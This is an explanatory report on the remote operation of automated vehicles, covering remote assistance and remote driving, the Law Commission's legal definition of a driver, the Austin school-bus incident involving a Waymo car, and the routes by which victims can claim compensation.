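# Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles: Liability, Regulation and Public Acceptance

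## What remote operation is and why self-driving vehicles need it

In remote operation, a person outside a vehicle helps, supervises or controls it over a wireless link. This remote operator may answer a query from the vehicle's software, watch its progress on a screen, or drive it from a desk with a steering wheel and pedals. The Law Commission's *Remote Driving* (2023), a paper advising the British government, describes an early example from 5 August 1921, when people in an army truck at an Ohio air base controlled a car by radio from 30 metres behind it. Mines, farms, ports and warehouses now use remote driving, often to keep people out of dangerous or unpleasant surroundings. It remained rare on public roads until companies began taking the drivers out of their vehicles.

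They have now done so on a large scale. By October 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was operating some 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Herger (2026) in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. In September it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, according to state regulator data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, was present in 30 cities by October, according to Baidu's quarterly results as reported by 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*, though that count seems to include cities where it is only testing.

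### What the vehicle can do alone

Most writers on the subject use the terms defined in J3016, a standard published by SAE International, an association of engineers. The dynamic driving task is the real-time work of driving: steering, braking, accelerating, and noticing and responding to whatever is on the road. It does not include choosing the destination. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform that entire task for a sustained period.

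The standard ranks automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and Levels 3 and 4 matter most here. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system drives but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, high automation, the system drives and, if it cannot continue, stops the vehicle without anyone's help. Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel are Level 4. A Level 5 system could drive wherever a human driver could, but this is not yet possible. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* that researchers and practitioners agree that current systems cannot handle every traffic situation that a driver in the vehicle manages today.

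A Level 4 system therefore has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers intend it to drive. These may be limited by place, road type, speed, time of day or weather. Regulators can quickly narrow the service area further. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after its cars had entered work zones, and that the company paused freeway rides in every market.

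When an automated driving system reaches a limit mid-journey, its last resort without human help is the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. This lowers the risk of a collision, but a car stopped in a traffic lane still holds up the vehicles behind it and strands its passengers. Someone has to get it moving again, and a remote operator can usually do that sooner than a technician who has to travel to the car.

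### One request for help

Shi and colleagues divide the work of driving software into three stages: sense, plan and act. In the first, the software works out where the car is, identifies the objects around it and predicts where they will move. In the second, it picks an action such as waiting or overtaking, draws a collision-free path and assigns speeds to it. In the third, it turns the result into steering, throttle and braking. Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a delivery lorry that fills its lane, on a street where passing means crossing a solid line. The planning stage fails because the lorry may be parked or about to leave, and every path around it breaks a traffic rule.

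So the car stops, and its on-board equipment compresses the camera pictures and other sensor data and sends them to a control centre with a request for help. Software at the operator's workstation decompresses and displays the data. The operator sees that a driver is unloading boxes and that no traffic is coming. The operator may then click to approve a manoeuvre the system has already proposed, or mark a few points on a map, which software joins into a path.

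The answer enters the automated driving system's software at the sense or plan stage, as one more piece of information. The system compares it with what its own sensors detect and may carry it out, change it or reject it, which makes this remote assistance rather than driving. Germany wrote this process into its Road Traffic Act in 2021 for Level 4 vehicles. Under the Act, the remote person is called the technical supervisor and may release a manoeuvre or suggest another, but the vehicle must verify the suggestion and be able to reject it if it would put someone at risk.

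However, the final check is weaker than it sounds, as Shi and colleagues explain. If an operator tells the system that it can drive through a space where it had detected an object, the system may disregard the object. It may also be leaving its operational design domain, outside which it cannot reliably avoid collisions. Shi and colleagues require the operator to keep watching in such cases. The assurance that a remote assistant "only advises" is therefore weakest in some of the situations that prompt a call for advice.

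Nor are the questions always about lorries. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, lists what an assistant may have to settle:

- what a hand signal from someone directing traffic means;
- how to read a traffic light or sign that looks unusual;
- whether a shape ahead is a person or an optical effect;
- whether a car can safely move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian.

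Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, considers these to be driving decisions that the companies have relabelled as advice.

Such calls are routine. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote assistance stops by Waymo's cars in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1,760 a day and one every 200 miles or so. That is about 4 stops per 100 rides, but nearly half the miles had no passenger aboard, so many of the stops probably inconvenienced no rider. The fleet drove 18 per cent further than in the previous quarter and stops rose in proportion, though two quarters are too few to show a trend.

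### Remote driving and remote monitoring

A remote driver performs the dynamic driving task, usually at a workstation with a steering wheel, pedals and several monitors showing a live wide-angle view from the vehicle. The driver may take over for one difficult stretch, then hand control back to the automated system, or may drive the whole trip. In the latter case, the vehicle needs no automated driving system.

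In a framework published in June 2026, Shi and colleagues argue that the difference between remote driving and remote assistance depends on the stage at which the vehicle uses the operator's input, not on whether the operator has a wheel and pedals. The operator is driving if the input goes to the controllers or actuators, in the act stage, and assisting if it goes no further than sensing or planning. They give the example of a car that has stopped in front of a dark patch, which may be an obstacle or a shadow. The operator turns a steering wheel, or holds it straight, to show what a driver would do. The car's software treats the gesture as an answer about the patch and then drives the car itself, so the operator is assisting despite using a steering wheel.

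The term "remote management" has been used in conflicting ways. In one discussion paper before a United Nations road-safety forum, it covers remote driving, monitoring and assistance. In a 2022 survey of the field, it covers only jobs unrelated to driving, such as dispatching cars and talking to passengers. Because of such differences, a group from Germany's federal road research institute, the country's aerospace centre, two technical universities, the car-parts maker Valeo and a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary wanted agreement on terms.

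Engineers can apply their test to a design before anyone builds it, but a police officer or a crash victim cannot apply it by looking at the operator's desk, because the answer is in the vehicle's software. Koopman objects more fundamentally to the industry's own version of the distinction, arguing that what matters for safety is whether the operator's decision can hurt someone, and that advice can do so as well as a steering command can. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Shi and colleagues classify systems, while Koopman asks who should answer for the harm, which a classification does not have to decide.

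Remote monitoring is harder to classify. Shi and colleagues do not treat it as a separate form of remote operation, because a person can only monitor effectively for a purpose, which is either to assist or to drive. A remote driver must watch all the time, while a technical supervisor under German law need not and acts when the vehicle requests it. Someone who watches one vehicle continuously, ready to press a stop button, is a difficult case, though the Law Commission would class them as a driver.

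### Why delay matters more to a remote driver

Latency is the delay between something happening at the vehicle and the operator seeing it, or between a command and its effect. A remote driver faces both delays, reacting to an image that is already out of date with a correction that takes more time to reach the vehicle.

Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, collected early measurements of delay and its effect on remote driving. One field test over a 4G network found an average video delay of 183 milliseconds. Some experiments found that steady delays below 170 milliseconds had little effect on driving, while others found little effect below 300. Performance got worse somewhere between 300 and 700. On a closed track, with a constant delay of half a second, a remote driver could keep a real car in its lane at 30 km/h. A car travels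 about 4 metres in half a second at that speed, and nearly 14 metres at 100 km/h. Most of these trials took place in simulators or on empty tracks, and Goodall doubted that the results would apply to real traffic. The network figures also predate the wide use of 5G.

A varying delay, which engineers call jitter, can be worse than a longer but constant one. In a 2017 experiment that Goodall describes, researchers took a connection whose delay varied around an average of 97 milliseconds and slowed it to a constant 358 milliseconds. Driving errors fell by half, presumably because people can learn to steer ahead of a lag that never changes. But the added delay also means the operator reacts later if a child runs into the road, and Goodall warned that it could be disastrous in a sudden emergency.

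Network delay is much less of a problem for remote assistance. The car is ideally stationary when it requests help, and an instruction such as "pass the lorry on the left" is usually still valid two seconds later. If a pedestrian steps out in the meantime, the onboard automated system is meant to brake. Goodall concluded that existing mobile networks were probably good enough for assistance, and confined the discussion of technical feasibility to remote driving. Delay still does some harm, since traffic waits behind the car and an answer about a green light is out of date once the light changes.

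Remote assistance and remote driving differ even more when the connection is lost. A remotely assisted car still has its own system to drive it, but a remotely driven car has no driver and must do something by itself. Trilvee, a British company developing remotely driven rental vehicles, told the Law Commission that its cars would switch on the hazard lights, brake firmly and hold their course. Oxbotica, a developer of self-driving software, replied that simple braking might be enough in some places, but that others could require a manoeuvre based on object detection and knowledge of the road layout. That takes a good part of an automated driving system, so remote driving may still need a lot of automation. The Law Commission had asked whether such a fallback would need to be regulated as an automated driving system.

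### What people use it for

The stuck robotaxi is the commonest case in this literature, but the Law Commission found several others.

Rental companies want remote drivers to bring cars to customers. A driver who delivers a car in person has to get back to base afterwards, which makes delivery expensive. With remote driving, the car arrives empty, the customer drives it normally, and a remote driver then takes it away to park. The German company Vay received a permit from Hamburg in December 2022 to try this in one district without a safety driver on board. Since nobody is inside while the car is driven remotely, only other road users are at risk.

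Remote operation is attractive for lorries because an automated system can drive on the motorway and a remote driver can handle the roads at either end. Hauliers in many countries are short of drivers, partly because younger people do not want to spend nights away from home. A desk job with shifts might suit them better. Shuttles are another use, and EasyMile ran trials of them in France with no safety driver on board.

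A company testing a new driving system normally puts a safety driver in the vehicle, ready to intervene, but a small delivery vehicle may have no seat for one. A remote safety driver may then be the only way to test it. The American company Nuro used remote safety drivers for its R2X delivery vehicle, and the federal road-safety agency accepted the remote operator as a fallback when it exempted the vehicle from certain standards.

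Most respondents to the Law Commission's consultation supported at least some remote driving of automated vehicles. They were more divided about cars with no self-driving ability, and some doubted that anyone could ever drive those safely from a distance.

### What a perfect link would leave open

Remote operators would still make mistakes even if engineers gave them a flawless picture, no delay and a connection that never dropped. In January 2024, by Koopman's account, a Waymo robotaxi went through a red light because a remote operator had given it the wrong command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the car. Nobody reported an injury. If the rider had been hurt, better video would not have settled whether the operator, the operator's employer or the maker of the driving system should pay, or whether anyone had committed an offence.

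Those are non-technological obstacles, in the sense that better engineering alone does not remove them. They include the permits a company needs, where the operator may sit, how many vehicles one person may look after, and the public's willingness to ride in or walk beside vehicles with no driver on board. They still depend on the technology. For example, a regulator who wants to limit the number of vehicles per operator has to know how often the vehicles request help.

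Companies were already adopting remote operation widely in 2020, but little had been written about it. Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, asked in a single paper whether the law in American states allowed a driver to be outside the vehicle, whether that driver could be in another country, how many operators a national fleet would need, and what would happen to professional drivers' jobs. The answers affect one another, so the questions belong together. For instance, if a company may hire operators abroad at lower wages, it can afford more of them for the same number of cars, and stopped cars wait less time for help.

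The paper discusses compensation for victims only briefly and public acceptance hardly at all. This is understandable given its date. In July 2020, only three companies had registered to test vehicles in California without a driver inside, and almost nobody had yet ridden in such a vehicle or been hit by one.

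## When a person at a distance counts as the driver

Traffic law places most of its duties on the driver, so applying it to a control centre requires knowing which of the people there are driving. This determines who needs a driving licence, who must watch the road, and who has committed an offence if the car breaks the rules. American states have their own definitions. For Britain, the Law Commission's 2023 advice gave a working definition to support its proposed reforms. That definition is a good one to test because the Commission explained each choice and recorded the objections.

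### Any one part of the task is enough

Under the Law Commission's definition, a driver is an individual who does any one of these things:

- steers;
- brakes, releases a brake or accelerates;
- monitors the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" in how it drives.

An individual here means a human being. One respondent to the consultation asked whether an automated driving system could also be a driver. The Law Commission replied that the law could not simply treat it as one, because a driver must have reached a minimum age, may have to give a breath or blood sample, and can go to prison. Software may perform the whole dynamic driving task, but it needs separate rules.

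Respondents disagreed more about whether performing one part of the driving task should be enough to make someone the driver. A significant minority wanted to count only people who perform all of it, and some developers described interventions they considered less than driving, such as releasing the brakes. But English courts have often counted very limited actions as driving. In a case reported in 1983, a drunk man released the parking brake from the driving seat, and the car rolled 30 feet. The steering lock was on and the key was not in the ignition, yet the court convicted him of driving under the influence. In 2018 a man pleaded guilty to dangerous driving after he had set his car's driver assistance to 40 mph on a motorway and moved to the passenger seat.

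The Law Commission thought the courts were right, because otherwise there could be nobody legally responsible for the driving. If software steers and a person brakes, the software is not performing the whole driving task, so the car is not driving itself. If the person is not a driver either, nobody is responsible. The Law Commission therefore gives anyone who performs part of the task all of a driver's duties, including those for insurance, roadworthiness and children's seat belts. This could be unfair to someone at a desk who cannot see that the tyres are bald, so it also proposed to make the employer answerable for many of these duties.

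Under the monitoring clause, a person watching remotely counts as a driver when safety depends on them noticing a hazard and acting at once. They are driving even before they touch the controls, and failing to act could amount to careless or dangerous driving. The clause does not cover someone who watches only to plan routes or look after passengers.

In an earlier draft, this clause covered only people who would respond by steering, braking or accelerating. Oxbotica objected, giving the example of an operator who has no driving controls but must flag obstacles that the car's sensors have missed. That car could not count as self-driving, since a self-driving car must be safe with nobody watching. Under the draft it would have had no driver either, so it would have been illegal even if the person and software together were safe. The Law Commission accepted the point and extended the clause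 to any input that makes the vehicle change speed or direction, so if a car needs someone watching to be safe, that person is its driver.

### Beyond line of sight

The Law Commission wanted extra regulation only for drivers who are "beyond line of sight". These drivers are outside the vehicle and its trailer, and they rely on cameras, screens, binoculars or some other aid besides spectacles to see at least part of what matters for safety.

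The test depends on what the person can see, not on how far away they are. The Law Commission heard of a planned trial in which a safety driver would follow an automated vehicle in a second car. The safety driver would see the vehicle and the road on either side of it, but would need a camera to see the road in front of it. This counts as beyond line of sight, even though the vehicle is in plain view. Someone who drives a heavily armoured vehicle by camera is not covered, because they are inside it.

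The distinction exists because, if the equipment fails, a person standing near the car can still see the hazards and drive competently, while a person in a control room loses the information they need. International rules also already limited remote-control manoeuvring from nearby to a range of 6 metres and a speed of 5 km/h, and did not allow it on public roads.

### Why advice is not driving

Remote assistants are not drivers under this definition if they only advise an authorised vehicle (one that regulators have approved as self-driving) and do not monitor it in the way just described. The Law Commission started from the settled rule that a person who advises a human driver, such as a driving instructor or a banksman guiding a reversing lorry, is not driving. It saw no reason to treat advice to software differently, provided that the software takes the advice into account but determines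 a safe path itself.

The Academy of Robotics, a British developer, drew a similar distinction between remote driving and advice. It said a remotely driven vehicle always follows the path it receives, whereas advice is "a probabilistic alternative which gets processed by the AV software".

Oxbotica doubted that there was a real difference between advising a vehicle and controlling it. In a modern car, electronics sit between the pedals and the brakes, so even a driver in the front seat is in a sense only advising. If that driver steers at a brick wall, automatic emergency braking may stop the car against the driver's wishes, yet nobody concludes that the driver was only an adviser. The Law Commission conceded that the line between advice and control can blur, called it "a matter of fact and degree", and left the courts to draw it in each case.

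It also tried to make the distinction between a remote driver and a remote assistant matter less. Under its proposals, a victim's compensation would not depend on whether a person or the software was driving, and one licensed company would be responsible for both. The distinction would matter mainly in criminal law, where a driver can commit many more offences than an assistant.

### A question about a school bus

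At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. The main account of what followed is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central barrier. The bus was in the right-hand westbound lane, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

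The Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all. The weather was clear, the road was dry, and there was no crash.

British advice has no legal force in Texas, but we can apply the Law Commission's definition to the agent. The agent did not steer, brake or accelerate. The agent's answer did cause a stationary car to move, as in the case of the drunk man and the parking brake. But his car rolled once the brake was off, while the Waymo's software determined whether to proceed and controlled the speed and path. The agent also does not seem to have been monitoring the car, which had already stopped, had sent one question and could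 have kept waiting. So the agent was probably an assistant rather than a driver.

That conclusion could change if Waymo expected the agent to keep watching as the car passed the bus, and to stop the car if a child ran out. The agent would then have been monitoring with a view to immediate intervention, and therefore driving. The NTSB has not said what the agent's instructions were.

The result is still uncomfortable because all the duties of a driver apply to a man who lets a car roll 30 feet, but none apply to a person whose wrong answer sends a car past a bus full of children.

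### What investigators have found so far

The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March 2026. Its investigation also covers other cases in which Waymo cars passed school buses in Austin, and these may not all have the same explanation.

Waymo had already found one fault that did not involve an answer from a human agent. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, the company said that an August 2025 software release had changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on to avoid blocking it. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the agent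 in Michigan answered "No".

The incidents continued, and in November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had been adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Austin's school district alone documented 19 in the 2025 school year (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). A fall in citations would be good news, but it would not be enough to determine whether the cause was better software or better answers from remote staff.

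### Is answering the question part of driving?

The companies argue that the automated system is the only driver and that it alone is responsible for driving safely. They reason that whoever decides how the vehicle moves is the one driving, that a remote assistant has no driving controls, and that the system checks the assistant's input and may reject it.

Except at Tesla, there is little dispute about whether remote staff operate a vehicle's controls. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the driverless-lorry company's assistants to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. May Mobility replied that its staff have no access to steering, braking or speed. Philip Koopman and the journalist Junko Yoshida, who have worked on the question together, accept this. Koopman's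 *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* makes clear that they do not imagine people overseas steering robotaxis through American cities.

Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, argues that driving includes recognising objects and reading traffic signals, as well as deciding how the vehicle moves. He is replying to an industry consortium that wrote in 2023 that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT", meaning the dynamic driving task. The SAE standard supports his view, since its definition of that task includes detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events. Determining whether a vehicle is a school bus with its signals on, for example, requires recognition and classification.

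Under the same standard, however, remote assistance is not driving, and one example of assistance is a person telling a stopped car that the object in its lane is an empty bag. The two positions are compatible because the standard excludes only the real-time driving task from remote assistance. On that reading, the Austin agent did work that would have been driving if someone at the wheel had done it in the moment, but was assistance because the car had stopped to wait for the agent's answer. Koopman objects that stopping the car does not make a wrong answer any less dangerous once the car starts again.

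Koopman also argues that a person who answers a vehicle's request for input shares responsibility for the consequences, because the request has a purpose only if the answer can change what the car does. If the system's confidence were high enough for it to act alone, it would not send the request.

A remote assistant affects safety, but that does not make the assistant a driver, because a banksman's signals also change what a lorry does. The better reason to treat the two differently is that a banksman advises a human driver with a legal duty to look, while the assistant advises software, which has no such duty. Koopman calls saying that a computer is responsible "accountability laundering", since a computer is not a legal person. The Law Commission saw the same danger and addressed it by making a licensed company answerable. Koopman's complaint is much weaker where the law names such a company,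 but it still applies where the law does not.

### Six roles in place of two

Koopman and Yoshida think "driver or assistant" is the wrong question. They divide the work into six roles, each of which someone can perform on site or remotely, and they do not want to relabel every assistant as a driver. The Law Commission's definition would treat the remote versions roughly as follows.

| Role | What the person does | Remote example | A driver for the Law Commission? |
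|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls at least one aspect of the vehicle's motion | Steers from a desk | Yes |
| Supervisor | Watches, and must notice danger and step in without being asked | Watches live video with a stop button to hand | Yes |
| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a plan when the vehicle asks | Says whether a traffic light is red | Usually not |
| Responder | Deals with an open-ended problem after something has gone wrong | Plans a way out for a stuck car, or talks to the police at a crash | Only if they drive the car |
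| Standby | Stays alert and ready to take on another role | Waits in a call centre for the next request | Not until they take on a driving role |
| Maintainer | Charges, cleans, repairs and diagnoses | Decides whether a car with a fault warning should end its trip | No |

Unlike a supervisor, who has to notice the problem, a decider can rely on the vehicle to detect it and request help. When the vehicle requests help because it can't determine what to do next, the decider becomes a responder. Koopman considers the responder's work potentially the most critical for safety, because it begins after the software has failed. After a crash, for example, a responder may have to work out, perhaps using damaged sensors, whether somebody is trapped under the car.

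In Koopman's scheme, the agent in Michigan was a decider, who owed reasonable care in giving that one answer but did not take on a driver's duties for tyres and seat belts. This category fits the facts better than either of the older labels. The scheme also separates deciders from maintainers, whereas the Law Commission's definition groups both as people who are not driving.

Koopman's scheme includes less detail on what should happen when someone performs a role badly. Koopman leaves the details of liability for another occasion, but thinks states should be free to regulate the people in every role. Koopman also warns against blaming people for failing at a job that nobody could do reliably. An agent with a few seconds and a poor picture may give a wrong answer through no fault of their own.

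### The case for treating it as ordinary

Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter on transport, thinks much of the alarm about Waymo's remote staff is misplaced. At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer confirmed that some of them work in the Philippines, and some commentators took this as a confession that the cars do not drive themselves. In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Miller (2026) points out that Waymo had publicly described its remote assistance in May 2024. He adds that taxi drivers radio their dispatchers and lorry drivers consult their fleet managers, and nobody concludes that they cannot drive. He argues that a car that requests help in unclear situations is better designed than one that freezes or guesses.

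Miller is right about the history and the design, but the comparison with dispatchers is limited because a taxi driver who hears bad advice on the radio can check it by looking out of the window. Miller also compares remote assistants to air traffic controllers, who do not fly the aircraft. But controllers need qualifications, and everyone accepts that their work affects safety, so this comparison supports Koopman's position at least as well as Waymo's.

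Miller still sees problems with the practice, arguing that the industry prefers not to draw attention to its remote staff and that regulators have been slow to plan for them.

### Can the car refuse bad advice?

Much of the companies' argument depends on the automated system's ability to reject a mistaken suggestion. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, every company gave Markey some assurance of this kind, but the assurances varied in strength. The robotaxi company Zoox wrote that its vehicle would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Motional wrote that its car will not proceed if it detects a risk such as an object in its path, whatever the remote agent suggests. Waymo wrote only that its system "can" reject suggestions if it deems this appropriate.

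In Austin, the Waymo accepted a remote agent's false answer and broke the law, which Markey's office said cast doubt on the assurances. The incident disproves any claim that these systems reject every unsafe suggestion, but it doesn't show that they are unable to refuse one. The car might well have braked for a child in the road, and Waymo says its sensors keep detecting people while a car passes a school bus. Nobody has published what the software calculated after the agent answered, or whether the car would have driven on regardless of the answer.

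The case exposes a weakness in the reasoning. A car can reject advice that contradicts something it has detected with confidence, such as a solid object ahead. But it requests help when it lacks that confidence, which is when it has the least basis for rejecting the advice. This check is therefore likely to be better at preventing collisions than at catching mistakes about what a signal means. When a school bus shows its stop signal, for example, the car may not yet be able to detect the children the signal protects, so it may have no basis for rejecting wrong advice to pass.

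Markey's office also asked whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether the agent had seen an outdated picture because of a slow connection. Neither is a likely explanation. Waymo's staff who need only a foreign licence work abroad, and this agent was in Michigan. The stop arms were still out when the car passed, so a picture a fraction of a second old should have shown much the same scene.

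One incident is not enough to calculate a failure rate. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene, and none has published how often its vehicles reject the staff's suggestions. Motional reported no crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. When asked about this, Aurora repeated that its staff only advise, and May Mobility called the information confidential.

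### Harder cases

Whether a person whose only control is an emergency stop counts as the driver should depend on what the button does and why the person presses it. European Union rules allow a remote operator to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, the action that brings a vehicle to a safe stop, and state that this is not driving. But TRL, a British transport research company, told the Law Commission that if the manoeuvre is simply an emergency stop, asking for it looks very much like braking. The person is making a request if the car chooses where and how to stop, but is braking if the button applies the brakes at once. If the company relies on the person to spot hazards, that person is driving even on a shift when they never press the button.

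Approving a manoeuvre that the car has proposed is usually assistance. The European rules permit it while the vehicle is at a standstill, and they require the automated system to go on doing the driving. The standstill matters because the person has time to look and the car can safely wait. If the car needed approval for a lane change at 50 km/h within two seconds, the person would have to be watching already, and would probably be a driver under the monitoring clause. Motional told Markey that its exchanges typically take place when the car is stationary or moving very slowly, which doesn't rule out some at higher speeds.

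A person who draws a path for the car is harder to classify. Under the SAE standard, a person who gives the car a new route around road works is an assistant, and Motional's agents may suggest two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area. On the Academy of Robotics' test, the person who draws a path is assisting if the software weighs it against alternatives and driving if the software simply follows it. Many systems may fall in between, following the path unless something is in the way. Oxbotica's brick wall example makes these systems hard to classify, because an ordinary car with automatic emergency braking also stops for obstacles and its driver is still a driver. Stopping for an obstacle therefore cannot be enough to make the person who drew the path an assistant. The software would also have to handle the rest of the driving task, including following traffic rules and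 anticipating what other road users may do.

Tesla's case is easier because its remote staff sometimes drive the car. In a letter to Markey dated 26 March 2026, the company wrote that they may "temporarily assume direct vehicle control" in rare cases, after every other intervention has failed. According to TechSpot, they may take over only at 2 mph or less, and may drive at up to 10 mph if the automated system grants them access. While they do this, they are drivers operating beyond line of sight. The low speed reduces the harm they can do but does not change their status. The 10 mph (16 km/h) limit is more than three times the one in the international rules for a person manoeuvring a car from within 6 metres.

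Waymo may have a similar case on a smaller scale. It told Markey that its American Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other incidents, could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Whether those staff would be driving depends on how they move it. The European rules let a remote operator request that a stopped vehicle move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, and count this as assistance because the automated system does the driving. A Tesla operator who moves a car the same few metres by direct control is driving. That operator may have been assisting the automated system a minute earlier, so nobody can tell afterwards which rules applied unless the company recorded when the operator took control.

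## Who compensates the victim after a remote operator intervenes

A pedestrian injured by a robotaxi needs money for treatment, lost earnings and perhaps years of care, whoever was driving. Civil liability is the duty to pay for such harm, and it is separate from any punishment. Several people and companies may be liable after a remote operator intervenes, and getting compensation from them can be easy or nearly impossible, depending on what the law requires the victim to prove.

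### The routes to compensation

Victims in Britain and the United States usually seek compensation by suing for negligence. The victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, and so caused damage that the law compensates. Each element must be shown to be more likely than not. A remote driver owes other road users the same duty as any driver. A remote assistant probably owes them a duty too, because a wrong answer can foreseeably injure someone. However, the assistant may dispute causation by arguing that the car could have rejected the advice.

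Few remote operators could pay a large award themselves, so victims look to the employer. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes at work. The victim still has to prove that the employee was negligent and was doing the employer's work at the time. The rule does not normally apply to a company that hires an independent contractor. If a robotaxi company buys remote assistance from an outside firm, that firm is the employer. A victim who wants to sue the robotaxi company may then have to show that the robotaxi company itself was careless, for example in how it chose the contractor or designed the job.

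Product liability law allows a victim to claim against the producer of a defective product. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. The producer can still avoid liability through the development risks defence, by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Rules in the United States vary by state. In Texas, a victim who blames the design must show that a safer alternative was feasible. Lawyers have long disputed whether software on its own is a product, but the European Union's revised directive expressly covers software in its rules for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

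German law makes the vehicle's keeper strictly liable, so the keeper pays even if nobody was careless. The keeper is whoever runs the vehicle at their own expense and controls its use, which for a robotaxi is normally the fleet company. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the victim has to prove only that the death, injury or property damage arose from the vehicle's operation. The keeper is not liable if it proves force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that no reasonable care could have prevented. It is also generally not liable if someone used the vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent, unless the keeper's own fault made this possible. This second exception could matter if a hacker took control.

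In Britain, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* lets the victim of a self-driving vehicle accident claim directly from the vehicle's insurer without proving that anyone was at fault. After paying, the insurer may try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

### Why the defendants can blame one another

The 2018 Act does not cover every crash that involves a remote operator, and the Law Commission examined what happens to the victims it leaves out. In principle they have a claim, and they would normally sue both the remote driver, who must be insured against their own negligence, and the employer, who is vicariously liable. If an operator looks away from the screen and steers into a cyclist, this works about as well as it does for any other crash.

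Compensation is harder to obtain if the connection drops, the software that should then stop the car fails, and the car hits someone. The operator can say that the controls had stopped responding, and the employer can blame the mobile network. The network provider can reply that it never guaranteed a signal. The software developer can blame the way another company installed its product, and the vehicle's manufacturer can say that the brakes worked but received no command. Each may be partly right, and the victim has to find out who is liable.

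A claim against the network provider is especially hard to prove. John Rainbird, a respondent to the Commission's consultation, pointed out that network performance can fall as a provider takes on more customers. Unless the provider has promised to give remote driving priority, a victim may never be able to show that poor service at the time of the accident was due to negligence.

Hidden defects cause a similar problem. When a defect in an ordinary vehicle causes a crash, English law normally holds the driver or employer liable unless they show that they took all reasonable care and the defect was hidden. In practice insurers often pay because this defence is hard to prove. The British Insurance Brokers' Association warned that more complex technology might change insurers' attitude. The victim would then have to sue a producer. A consumer group told the Commission that such claims are so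 complex that law firms might stop taking them on a no-win, no-fee basis, and personal injury lawyers said that manufacturers can afford to outspend an individual. A badly injured person may go without early rehabilitation during the case, and a small claim may cost more to bring than it is worth.

Paul Erdunast, a barrister, noted that under the English rule on legal costs, a victim who sues the wrong party may have to pay that party's costs, which could use up the damages won from someone else. Britain has an online portal where people can pursue small road traffic claims without a lawyer, but the insurance law firm DAC Beachcroft told the Commission that the portal cannot pass a claim on to a manufacturer.

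It may even be unclear who was driving. Richard Morris, a road-safety researcher, described a connection with so much jitter that control passes back and forth between the remote driver and the software that stops the car, and liability shifts with it. United Nations rules set out how an automated lane-keeping system must hand control to a person in the driving seat. The Commission found no equivalent rules for handing control to a remote driver, and each developer arranged this in its own way.

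These were predictions from 41 respondents, many of whom had a stake in the answer, and the Commission cited no remote driving claim that had gone wrong in this way. But the argument rests on the number of companies involved and the fact that they, rather than the victim, hold the evidence, so it doesn't need many examples.

### The options and the choice

The Commission had first suggested two reforms. One would have let victims sue the company that runs the remote driving for breach of specific legal duties, such as taking reasonable care that the connection is suitable. The other would have extended the approach of the 2018 Act to remote driving.

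Most comments favoured extending the Act. Under the other option, a victim would still have to show a lack of reasonable care over a network they know nothing about. The victim would receive no compensation if the company had taken every reasonable precaution but still lost the connection. Developers and claimants' lawyers, who often disagree, both supported the insurance approach.

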